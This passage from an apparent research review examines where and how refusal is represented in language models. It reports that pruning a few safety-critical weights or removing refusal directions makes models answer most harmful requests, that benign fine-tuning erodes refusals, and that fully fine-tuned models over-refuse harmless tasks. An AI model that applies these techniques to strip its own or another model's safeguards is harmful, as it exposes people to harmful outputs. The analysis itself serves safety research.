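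Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B appear in both studies. In Gemma, the chat direction works in the base model, but the base direction hardly works in the chat model. Both results can be true because the two transfers test different things. Chat-to-base transfer tests whether the base model's later layers can already turn the chat direction into a refusal. Base-to-chat transfer tests whether the chat model acts on the base model's average difference between harmful and harmless requests. A base model answers many of the harmful requests, so that average mixes answered and refused cases, and much of it may reflect the topic of the request.

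The Llama base model refused 21 percent of harmful requests, and suppressing its own refusal direction only lowered this to 17 percent. A direction that barely controls refusal in the model it came from was unlikely to control it in another. The failed transfer in Llama is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning built a new mechanism, though it does count against the idea that the base model already had a ready-made refusal direction. A further complication is that the best layer and token position can differ between versions, and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) finds that further fine-tuning a chat model can shift them again.

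### When the direction appears

Researchers can examine the timing more closely in models with public checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, extracted a direction from each released stage of OLMo-2 1B. In the base model, the direction had a negligible effect, as expected of a model that rarely refuses. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed closely aligned with the final one through all later stages.

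In OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the base model's direction and the final refusal direction. This is about twice what matched random directions would reach, so the base model contains a weak precursor. Across 13 checkpoints from late pretraining, the precursor stabilized but came no closer to the final direction. Noise does not explain the low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The final direction is also among the lowest tenth of directions by activation variance, whereas the precursor is at about the 37th percentile, so fine-tuning seems to have written refusal into a nearly unused part of the residual stream.

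Moral content developed differently in the same model. Reblitz-Richardson represented it with three directions derived from datasets of moral and neutral text. These directions had nearly settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training did not change them.

Reblitz-Richardson then copied parts of this moral content between matched pairs of requests. The more he copied, the more the model's moral judgments shifted, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once he had copied a single harm direction. This fits the account in which the model already represented harm before safety training linked it to refusal. However, the causal result comes from 42 pairs in one model, and the same kind of test suggested that Llama-3.1-8B uses a broader range of moral content when it refuses. At the token where the decision forms, the representation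 has only 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four models he examined, including GPT-OSS-20B, an MoE model.

A cosine similarity of 0.155 is compatible with the clear separation that Arditi and colleagues saw in their base models. If the means for harmful and harmless requests lie 10 units apart, they are still 1.55 units apart along a direction with that similarity to the line between them. That gap is enough to separate the requests clearly if they vary by only half a unit along the direction, as one would expect if it is a low-variance direction. A chat model's refusal direction can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests in the base model even if fine-tuning built most of it.

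### One direction or several

Part of the reason refusal looks one-dimensional may lie in how developers write the training examples. Labunets starts from the gradient on the last layer's activation when the model learns to open its answer with a token t:

gradient = Wp − wₜ

Here wₜ is the output vector for that token, p contains the model's current probabilities for every token, and W contains all the output vectors. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I'm sorry", then wₜ is the same in each example, and the updates tend to point in similar directions. To test this, Labunets trained copies of OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. At similar refusal rates, the copies trained with more varied openings spread refusal over more dimensions and depended less on any single direction. This evidence, from one small model,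 suggests that the shape of the refusal direction depends a good deal on the fine-tuning data.

The reason for a refusal might also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge, such as refusing to give the phone number of someone who doesn't exist. They built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. Each set had one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable counterpart to each. They tested three instruct models and three versions they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

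The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. The two kinds separated most clearly in the last layers, where the shared component favoured words like "sorry" and the remainder distinguished words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently". Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason.

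The shared component probably doesn't represent harm, because asking for a fictional person's phone number harms nobody. It looks more like a general tendency to decline. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm directions vary across types of risk while refusal directions are more uniform. Son and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether this tendency existed before safety training. The claims of inability in outputs from LLaMA 1 and Pythia suggest one possible origin. Pretraining text may teach models to decline when they lack the ability or knowledge to answer, and safety training may then extend the same response to harmful requests.

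## How few weights does safety training need, and do they serve safety alone?

A chat model's refusals often depend on a single direction in its activations, so a very small change to the weights might be enough to produce them. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) tested this on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They often become worse at reasoning when trained to refuse, a loss known as the "safety tax".

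The training data paired harmful requests with a one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal. Full fine-tuning updated all the weights in one copy of each model, while LoRA trained only rank-1 updates to the MLPs in another. A classifier judged the answers to 310 harmful requests and rated the LoRA copies about as safe as the fully trained ones. Full training reduced accuracy on mathematics, science and programming problems. The LoRA copies stayed close to the original models on these problems, with small losses in some cases, such as the 14B model on programming. The harmful requests included no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

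### What a rank-1 update changes

An up projection that turns a residual stream vector of 4,096 entries into 14,336 neurons has 4,096 × 14,336 = 58,720,256 weights. A rank-1 update baᵀ is the product of a column b of 14,336 numbers and a row aᵀ of 4,096, so training sets only 18,432 numbers, about 0.03 percent of the number of weights. Rank-1 updates to sixteen such matrices train 294,912 numbers. But baᵀ has an entry for every weight in the matrix, so even a rank-1 update can change all 58.7 million.

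With c for the scaling constant, the update adds this term to the MLP's output:

c(a·h) D[σ(Gh) ⊙ b]

The number a·h measures how far the incoming vector h points along the direction a, which training could align with harm. The gate projection G and the down projection D stay frozen, so the signal has to pass through neurons that earlier training built. Reusing existing neurons for safety would look much like this, but the same formula holds for a rank-1 update that teaches something unrelated to safety.

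In the 14B model, updating the up projections alone worked about as well as updating the whole MLP, and better on the two programming tests. Updating only the gate or only the down projections worked less well, and adding attention to the MLP updates made little difference. Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave open why the up projection works best of the three. It may be because the effect of an up-projection update depends on which gates are open and so can vary with the input, whereas a rank-1 update to the down projection can only add one fixed direction to the residual stream.

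They also trained the up projections in three overlapping sets of 16 layers, out of 48. Layers 17 to 32 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning. In mathematics and science, training this set worked as well as training every layer, and in programming it was slightly worse. Layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 did noticeably worse, even though layers 25 to 40 include half of the middle set. Layers 21 to 24 are in the middle set but neither of the others, so they may matter most, but no test isolated them.

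How small an update can be also depends on what the model already contains. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ten examples were enough to make reasoning models refuse effectively. Ten examples could hardly teach a network what is harmful, which suggests that the update reuses something already in the model. However, training a model to reason often weakens refusals it already had, so a small update may restore what earlier fine-tuning built rather than draw directly on pretraining. Low-rank updates are also not specific to refusal, since rank-1 adapters can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour.

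### Why a small update might spare other skills

Full fine-tuning on the same data changed the 14B model along many more directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

The σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength along independent directions, from largest to smallest. Singular values of 4, 2 and 2 give a stable rank of 1.5, and fifty equal ones give 50. In most layers the change had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, so its strongest direction accounted for only 1 to 2.5 percent of its total squared size. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that many of these directions are unnecessary for safety and interfere with reasoning.

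Their theory describes a single matrix that has learned one linear task, standing for reasoning, and then trains on another, standing for safety. The second task's inputs contain some noise along the directions that the first task uses. Full training suppresses the response to this noise and thereby erases the first skill. The error on the first task ends up at C or more, where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. A LoRA update of rank r has only r directions available. The best solution fits the new task first, and only the leftover rank erases the old skill. The error on the old task is then at most about

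C(r − s)/d

where s is the rank the new task needs and d is the stable rank of the weights behind the old skill. Suppose s is 1 and r is 4. With d = 118.5 the bound is 2.5 percent of C, and with d = 15.5 it is 19 percent. With d = 1.2 it exceeds C and guarantees nothing. In simulations with these three values of d, a wide range of ranks worked in the first case, a narrow range in the second and none in the third.

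On this account, LoRA helps when the new behaviour is simple and the old skill is complex. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman safety-trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and measured instruction following instead of reasoning. They found that LoRA no longer helped, which they attribute to instruction following being a simpler skill. But they did not measure that skill's dimension, and this model is also much smaller than the other three.

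Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, got a different result with larger chat models. They trained three of them on refusals only, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA (rank 8 by default). The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Measure | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
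|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | jailbreak success | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| | MMLU | 70% | 67% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | jailbreak success | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| | MMLU | 54% | 9% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | jailbreak success | 57% | 0% | 7% |
| | MMLU | 57% | 6% | 53% |

Knowledge might count as a complex skill, in which case the MMLU scores fit the theory. But LoRA also left open-ended conversation almost unchanged in quality in the Qwen and Llama models, and that skill is closer to the instruction following that suffered in Qwen2-1.5B. The model's size may therefore explain the earlier failure better than the skill's simplicity does. Mou and colleagues also found that very low ranks could reduce general performance slightly more than higher ranks, whereas under the theory the harm comes from excess rank.

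Models may keep some of the ability that full fine-tuning seems to destroy but refuse to use it. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, far above the 9 and 6 percent in the table. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman likewise note that theirs often refused programming problems. Both teams trained on refusals alone, and the gradient argument implies that such data does little to make a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

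How much a model forgets depends on the wording of the training answers as well as on rank. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* rewrote safety data to resemble what the model itself would produce. This raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the refusal dataset that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. The further the training text was from the model's own, the more reasoning ability the model lost.

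### Where training writes when nothing limits it

Unrestricted training may change layers that a small update can leave alone. Xue and Mirzasoleiman showed that updating 16 middle layers was enough to produce refusal in the 14B model, yet full fine-tuning produced changes of high stable rank in most layers. Post-training in general seems to change every part of a model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* compared related models from four families and found that none of their 291 to 339 weight tensors (matrices and other arrays of weights) stayed identical. The changes were slight, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between blocks of weights before and after post-training.

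The same training can also work in several different parts of a model. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) fine-tuned a model on ordinary assistant answers, with LoRA updates restricted to different groups of matrices. Every version trained the same number of parameters. The error on held-out answers fell by 0.248 when all groups could change, by 0.244 when only the matrices that write to the residual stream could, by 0.250 when only the attention value matrices and the MLP's input matrices could, and by 0.205 when only the query and key matrices could. This experiment did not measure refusal, but like Wang and Veitch's successful edits at random heads, it makes success in one place weak evidence of where training normally stores a behavior. The up projections could be the most efficient place to add refusal even if a developer's own training put it elsewhere.

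*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) is a small study of the same question using activations. Chaudhury compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 80 pairs of answers, where people had preferred one answer in each pair as more helpful or harmless. He copied one layer's activations from the instruct model into the base model and measured how far this shifted probability towards the preferred answer. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. A regression to predict the effect from how much each layer's activations had changed kept only layer 8 of the 16 layers. At layer 9, copying four components of the activations had the same effect as copying all of them.

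This result agrees with the layer tests on the 14B reasoning model, and it concerns preferences in general rather than refusal. It is weak evidence for a single site because the coefficient for layer 8 is negative, meaning that larger changes there went with smaller gains. Copying activations also cannot show whether the middle layers compute the preference or only pass it on.

### Weights that matter for refusal but little else

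Even if a few weights are enough to produce refusal, the same weights may serve other purposes. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusal and not for general ability. They gave every weight Wᵢⱼ the score

|Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

averaged over a set of example answers. This estimates how much the loss L on those answers would change if the weight became zero. They computed one set of scores from refusals of harmful requests and another from ordinary instructions. The "safety-critical neurons" are the weights that rank high on the first list but not on the second. (Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight, not for a whole entry of the MLP's longer vector.)

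Subtracting the second list was essential for preserving the model's general abilities. When they removed the top-scoring weights for refusal without doing so, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. After they spared the weights that matter for ordinary instructions, removing less than 3 percent of all weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100 percent, while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

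The same approach worked for directions, which Wei and colleagues call ranks. They found the directions in each layer's output that matter most for refusals and removed only the part outside the most important directions for ordinary instructions. In one setting, they used the top 6 safety directions and protected the top 96 general ones. The model then answered 71 percent of plain harmful requests and 97 percent of those with an added string designed to defeat refusals. Its general accuracy stayed at 0.58.

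This is good causal evidence that some weights matter much more for refusal than for the six general tasks. But the search was designed to find such weights, and its settings were chosen from a grid for the best separation, so the small number of weights needed is the more informative result. The top weights for refusal and for general ability overlapped less in the MLPs than in attention, which fits the success of MLP-only LoRA. Probes were a poor way to find these weights. They distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95 percent accuracy in more than half of the attention heads, but removing the most accurate heads separated refusal from general ability less well than removing the weights found by the search.

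Freezing the top safety weights does not reliably preserve refusal during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze increasing shares of these weights, then fine-tuned the model on harmless instruction examples, which can weaken refusal by themselves. After 10 examples, the attack success rate was 53 percent with nothing frozen and 23 percent with about two-thirds of the model's weights frozen. After 100 examples, the rates were 94 and 89 percent. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Removing weights can therefore show which ones refusal currently needs, but changes to other weights can still undo it.

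If a region of weights held safety, researchers should also find much the same region whichever examples they used. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tests whether regions found with different datasets converge, and concludes that safety is unlikely to lie in separable subspaces. It argues that safety overlaps with general ability because a model must understand a harmful request before it can refuse it. This overlap is also relevant to Xue and Mirzasoleiman's proof, which assumes that the two tasks' inputs carry their signals along perpendicular directions.

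### Projecting updates onto alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, started from the changes that training had made rather than from the effects of removal. They used five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the k strongest directions of the difference. If U holds these directions as columns, then

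P = UUᵀ

is a projection, which keeps the part of any matrix that lies along them and discards the rest. Suppose the only alignment direction is (1, 0) and one column of a new update is (3, 4). The projection keeps (3, 0), which has 9/25 or 36 percent of the column's squared size.

Next they fine-tuned the aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They projected each update onto the alignment directions, added only the projected part to the aligned weights and tested the result. If these directions were specific to safety, the projection should preserve more of the harmful update's effect than of the mathematical update's.

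Two controls tested whether the directions mattered, not just how much of the update survived. One projected the update onto k directions drawn at random from the alignment change, and the other onto directions from a random matrix. The main projection and both controls kept the same share of an update's squared size, whether the update was useful or harmful, so the harmful update was not concentrated in the alignment directions. Any difference in behaviour therefore comes from which directions each projection keeps.

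The strongest alignment directions generally preserved more of the gain in mathematics than the controls did, and also more of the harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to any kind of change in these directions. The same pattern appeared when they took the directions from a model trained only on safe answers.

The differences behind this conclusion are often small. In Llama 3.2 1B, with three-quarters of the directions kept, the harmfulness score on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 for the alignment directions and 3.55 and 3.56 for the controls. One result counts against the conclusion. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and kept a quarter of the directions, the harmfulness score was 1.56 for the alignment directions and 1.41 and 1.40 for the controls. Accuracy in mathematics was 75 percent in all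 three cases. A subspace partly specific to safety would produce this pattern, though a single difference of this size may be noise.

Removing the part of a mixed update that lies along the alignment directions reduced harmfulness but also lowered accuracy in mathematics, which makes it an unattractive defence. When the main directions of different updates were compared directly, the harmful update and the safety update were never the most similar pair. In models trained only on safe answers, the safety update was closer to the mathematical update than to the harmful one.

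The activations gave a similar result. The strongest directions for harmful prompts overlapped with those for mathematical prompts, sometimes more than the directions for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other. This is compatible with the existence of a refusal direction, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions along which activations vary most, and in OLMo-3 the refusal direction was among the lowest tenth by variance. Their method could easily miss a low-variance direction with a large effect. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that the largest changes are not specific to safety than that no safety-specific direction exists. Wei and colleagues could find more specific regions because they selected regions by the effect of removing them and explicitly avoided those needed for general ability.

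### What late updates have in common

Updates with opposite effects on safety may overlap simply because they come from the same network. Every gradient depends on the incoming activations, which are the same for a given text whether the training objective is useful or harmful. Ruscio and Thompson measured how strongly this shapes the final change in 14 comparisons of base and aligned models, using the 50 directions in which the incoming activations vary most. The changes to query and key matrices had 2.08 times as much of their squared size in these directions as chance would predict. That is still only about 2.5 percent of the change in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries.

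In the matrices that write to the residual stream, by contrast, Ruscio and Thompson found that alignment's changes barely favored the 50 directions that most strongly affect the model's word predictions. The share in those directions was only 1.10 times what chance would produce. Early in pretraining, the weights of these matrices had concentrated there, reaching 2.52 times chance after 1,000 steps in Pythia-410M. On its own, this difference would count against the idea that alignment simply reuses the structure built in pretraining, because the two seem to leave different structures in different matrices.

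But late pretraining leaves the same pattern as alignment. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000, the share of the changes to Pythia-410M's query and key matrices that lay in the main activation directions was 3.30 times what chance would give. Ruscio and Thompson then trained copies of the final model for 128 steps on ordinary text, example answers or preference pairs. All three showed the pattern in the query and key matrices, and in all three the share of the changes to the writing matrices that lay in the prediction directions was 1.42 times chance. The contrast therefore reflects when an update happens more than what it teaches. This result fits the gradient argument, since late updates follow activations that pretraining has already organised, but it cannot show whether refusal reuses any particular part of the model. It also makes the overlap reported by Ponkshe and colleagues less surprising.

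Mou and colleagues argue that safety updates occupy a separate region when developers use LoRA. They compared the eight strongest directions of each update with those of the original matrix. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA updates for finance and programming overlapped more with the original directions than the safety update did, and they damaged other abilities more. This suggests that refusal is easier to add separately than those skills. However, the matrix has thousands of directions, so a low similarity shows only that the update overlaps little with the strongest ones.

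Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to enforce such a separation in the 14B model. They took a rank-4 safety update and removed its components along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights, on both the input and output sides. The model became less safe, which suggests that part of the update worked through directions the model already used heavily. Scaling up the rest of the update by at most 25 percent made up for the lost safety.

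## Does the type of network decide which layers change?

Most of the experiments on depth, including the LoRA tests on the 14B reasoning model that favoured the middle layers, used dense transformers, so they cannot show whether a network with a different design would change in the same layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) compared 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters over 240 fine-tuning runs. The models came from four families: transformer encoders such as BERT, which read text in both directions; transformer decoders, the kind used in chatbots; the state-space model Mamba; and the recurrent network RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

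In all of these runs, Billa trained on Wikipedia sentences rather than safety data, with objectives such as predicting the next word or filling in hidden words. The results are therefore about fine-tuning in general and apply only indirectly to refusal.

### Change near the output

Billa recorded each model's activations on 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, before and after fine-tuning. At each depth, Billa rotated one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the distance between them. This distance is 0 if only the orientation changed and about 1.41 if the two sets are unrelated. A line fitted to the seven distances has a positive slope when change grows towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training and −0.03 in the other.

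The slope can be positive even when an earlier layer changed more than the last one. Billa trained the decoder Pythia-160M with SimCSE, an objective that pulls two encodings of the same sentence together. The slope was 0.42, but the distance rose from 0.13 near the input to 1.18 at 40 percent depth, then fell to 0.57 at the last layer.

Architecture had more to do with how concentrated the change was. By a second similarity measure, CKA, the last layer accounted for 98 to 100 percent of the change in the decoders GPT-2 and OPT, 69 percent in Mamba, and only 47 percent in Pythia and 56 percent in CodeGen, which are also decoders. These shares depend heavily on the measure. In next-word training, switching from CKA to the rotation-based distance lowers the last layer's share from 100 to 56 percent in OPT and from 59 to 28 percent in Pythia. OPT's change is more concentrated than Pythia's by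 both measures.

### Two block layouts and a control

GPT-2, OPT and BERT have sequential blocks, in which the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. Pythia and CodeGen have parallel blocks:

h″ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h)

Here attention and the MLP read the same vector, so the MLP cannot use what attention has found until the next layer.

Late layers might change more only because training takes larger steps there. They are closest to the loss, and Billa's default settings also gave lower layers smaller learning rates (though the slope stayed positive when all layers had the same rate). To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update ΔW after each step so that

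‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

where ‖W‖ is the overall size of the layer's weights. If two layers have weights of size 100 and the optimizer proposes updates of size 0.02 and 0.2, both updates become 0.1. Each keeps its direction. A pattern that came only from unequal step sizes should then disappear, and any remaining difference between models must come from something else, such as their architecture, their pretraining data or the objective.

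The table gives the slope under ordinary training and then with equalised steps. Barlow Twins, like SimCSE, trains the model's encodings of whole sentences.

| Model | Blocks | Word prediction | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125M | sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
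| Pythia-160M | parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

With a fourth objective included, sequential models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases. Billa writes that parallel models kept it only for causal language modelling, meaning next-word prediction and a close variant. That is true of CodeGen, but Pythia's slopes on these two objectives were 0.00 and 0.02. Pythia's layers still changed by different amounts where the slope was 0.00. The distance rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40 percent depth and fell to 0.48 at the last layer, so with equal steps this model changed most in the middle.

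The control may have caused the failures on SimCSE. Billa points out that objectives like SimCSE's give decoders' early layers almost no gradient, so equalising the steps magnifies updates that are mostly noise.

The difference between layouts reversed in the larger models. For next-word prediction with equalised steps, OPT-1.3B had a slope of 0.10 and Pythia-1.4B, the parallel model, had 0.27. Billa describes the gap as narrowing, and it did shrink from 0.30 to 0.17, but the parallel model now had the steeper slope. Each figure comes from a single run. The models also differ in pretraining data and tokenizer, and Billa acknowledges that a causal claim about block layout would need models that differ only in layout.

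A surviving slope also does not prove that late layers learn more, since the effects of earlier changes accumulate in the residual stream. In a small follow-up, Billa placed LoRA adapters at the layers that had changed most. This beat random placement in five of six comparisons on Mamba but gave mixed results on BERT. In most cases, spreading the adapters over all layers worked better than either targeted or random placement.

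### Transplants of refusal

Refusal does not seem to be located where activations change most. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training. One pair was based on a 28-layer reasoning model built on Qwen, and the other on a 32-layer Llama model. For each pair, they kept 90 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so copying weights could restore from 0 to 90 refusals.

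| Transplanted weights | Refusals restored, Qwen pair | Refusals restored, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 63 | 42 |
| All attention | 17 | 5 |
| First half of the layers | 29 | 30 |
| Second half of the layers | 38 | 2 |
| Last five layers | 13 | 0 |

The team then transplanted the MLPs four layers at a time, each time adding the group that restored the most refusals. They ran this search on three sets of requests for each pair, and layers 8 to 11 were added first in all six searches. This suggests some regularity across model families, but the pairs differed in how much each half of the network contributed. In the Llama pair, nearly all the transferable refusal came from the first half, while in the Qwen pair the second half restored somewhat more. Both pairs are dense transformers with sequential blocks, so block layout cannot explain the difference. The pairs do differ in their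 safety data and starting models.

In five of the six searches, adding another group of safety-trained MLPs reduced the number of refusals at least once. The parts of the network evidently depend on one another, so any layer-by-layer map of refusal is incomplete.

### Late layers that rely on early ones

Transplanting late layers may fail because they depend on input that only the tuned model's earlier layers provide. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) measured this dependence by splitting a base model and its instruction-tuned version at about 60 percent depth and running all four combinations of early and late layers.

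For each prompt, Zhou found the first position where the two models preferred different next tokens. The score Y is the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities). The effect of swapping in the tuned late layers is then

after base early layers: Δ_base = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

after tuned early layers: Δ_tuned = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

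where the first entry names the source of the early layers and the second the source of the late ones. If the late layers worked equally well on either input, the two effects would be equal.

Across five dense model pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Δ_base averaged 0.759 and Δ_tuned averaged 2.439, so the late changes keep about a third of their effect without the earlier ones. In odds, the late layers favoured the tuned model's token by a factor of about 2 with input from the base model's early layers and about 11 with input from the tuned model's. They made that token the model's first choice in 22 percent of cases with base early layers and 51 percent with tuned ones. The difference between Δ_tuned and Δ_base, which averaged 1.680, was positive in all five pairs and at every split Zhou tried from 40 percent depth to the final block. It fell to 56 percent of its size when Zhou used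 randomly chosen later disagreements instead of the first.

The calculation is symmetrical, so 1.680 is also the extra effect of the tuned early layers when tuned late layers follow them. The figure therefore can't be used to attribute the behaviour to one half of the network, but it is evidence against explaining instruction tuning as a self-contained addition near the output.

Zhou's other results suggest that the dependence comes largely from training rather than architecture. Seven models fine-tuned from the same Llama-3.1-8B base had differences ranging from −0.54 to 2.20. OpenMath2, which was trained on mathematics, had the lowest. On mathematical prompts, its late layers shifted the score by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own, so they worked well with what pretraining had already supplied. This result fits the reuse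 hypothesis better than the results for general instruction tuning do.

A controlled experiment by Zhou also supports this. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair received the format request in ordinary language, and the other received an invented code. Learning the code increased dependence on tuned early layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and dependence rose in all six paired runs. The base model already understands a request for JSON, but early layers have to learn what a new code means. By analogy, refusal training that relies on a familiar notion of harm should need fewer early changes than training on an unfamiliar rule, though Zhou did not test this. Safety prompts made up 150 of the 600 used for the five model pairs, and the averages combine them with conversation and formatting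 prompts.

### Do different architectures have their own depth?

*GRAFT*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, makes a stronger claim for the role of architecture. It compares instruction-tuned models before and after preference training and reports that the change concentrates at "architecture-specific" depths. *MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) describes the same peaks in more detail, placing them on average at layer 14 in Mistral-7B, layer 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 29 to 30 in OLMo-2 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

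The measure behind these peaks captures how activations turn between neighbouring layers. If Cₗ holds the centred activations of T tokens at layer l, then

M = CₗᵀCₗ₊₁ / T and S = (M − Mᵀ) / 2

S keeps the rotational part of the relation between the two layers. The peak is the layer where the size of S rises most after preference training.

The evidence for an architectural cause is weak. Llama's peak varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 13.4 layers in a 32-layer network, so its average of 20 is not very informative. The appendix of *MENTIS* also lists the same checkpoint as both the "before" and "after" model for Llama and for Mistral. This is probably a mistake, because comparing a model with itself should give almost no difference and the paper reports larger ones. Still, it leaves unclear which models the team compared.

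Tülu 3 is stronger evidence against the claim. It starts from the Llama-3.1-8B base, so it has the same architecture as Llama's own instruct model, but its peak is about ten layers later, near OLMo-2's. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. Saha and colleagues did not intervene on any of these layers, so the peaks show only where activations changed.

### Refusal without attention

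If refusal depended on attention, it should look different in networks that have none. A state-space model such as Mamba updates its running state s at every token:

sₜ = exp(ΔₜA)sₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dxₜ

Here xₜ is the input for the current token and yₜ is the output. The model computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the input, while A and D are fixed after training. Δₜ controls how quickly the old state fades and how strongly the current token affects the new state.

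Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, transferred refusal directions from two transformers to Falcon-Mamba-7B, using a rotation fitted to both models' activations on the same prompts. Suppressing the transferred direction weakened the Mamba model's refusals about as much as suppressing its own, while a random direction had little effect. The result was less clear in the recurrent model RWKV-6, where a random direction also did considerable damage. In the hybrid Zamba2, which combines Mamba layers with attention, the effect was strong in the Mamba branch and inconclusive in the attention branch. But attention appears only at intervals in Zamba2, so the Mamba branch covers more of the network.

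The best place to read the direction did depend on architecture. In each network, Bosco and Srinivasan got a more useful direction from the vector that a component adds to the residual stream than from the running total. Which of the two they then applied it to made little difference. They could also detect harm from Δₜ in Falcon-Mamba, but holding Δₜ constant did not change refusals. This is another case where a probe finds information at a point that does not control the behaviour.

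These results are good evidence that refusal doesn't require attention, but weaker evidence about what pretraining contributed, because all the models in the transfer tests had already received safety training. As in the transformer experiments, the directions may also represent harm as well as refusal, and models trained on similar text could share a representation of harm whatever their architecture.

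### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have given the same safety training to models that differ only in architecture. Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of architecture. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that the safest flagship models it tested were MoE models, but concluded that the effect of MoE architecture on safety "still remains unclear".

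Researchers could test this directly by pretraining sequential and parallel versions of one model on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and number of parameters. The models should have at least a billion parameters, because Billa's result changed with size, and each version would need several random seeds. Researchers would then fine-tune copies of every model on each of two refusal datasets separately and find the depth at which transplanted weights restore the most refusals. If block layout decides the location, that depth should differ more between layouts than between seeds, whichever dataset is used. If the fine-tuning data decides it, the depth should change with the dataset instead.

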